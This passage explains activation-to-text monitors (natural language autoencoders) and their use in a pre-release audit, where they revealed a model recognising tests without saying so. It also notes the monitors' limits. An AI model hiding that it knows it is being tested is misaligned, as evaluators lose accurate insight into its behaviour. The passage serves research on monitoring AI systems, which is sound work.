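Anthropic already runs production monitors based on translating activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduce a method for this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, and both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed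 cases in which the model had recognised a test without saying so.

A description in words can include something that nobody put on a list, whereas a position in a fitted space measures only the directions the developer chose. But the training that produces these descriptions rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truth, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), researchers still have a poor understanding of how well many monitoring techniques work and where they fail. Lindsey says that Anthropic's activation-based tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
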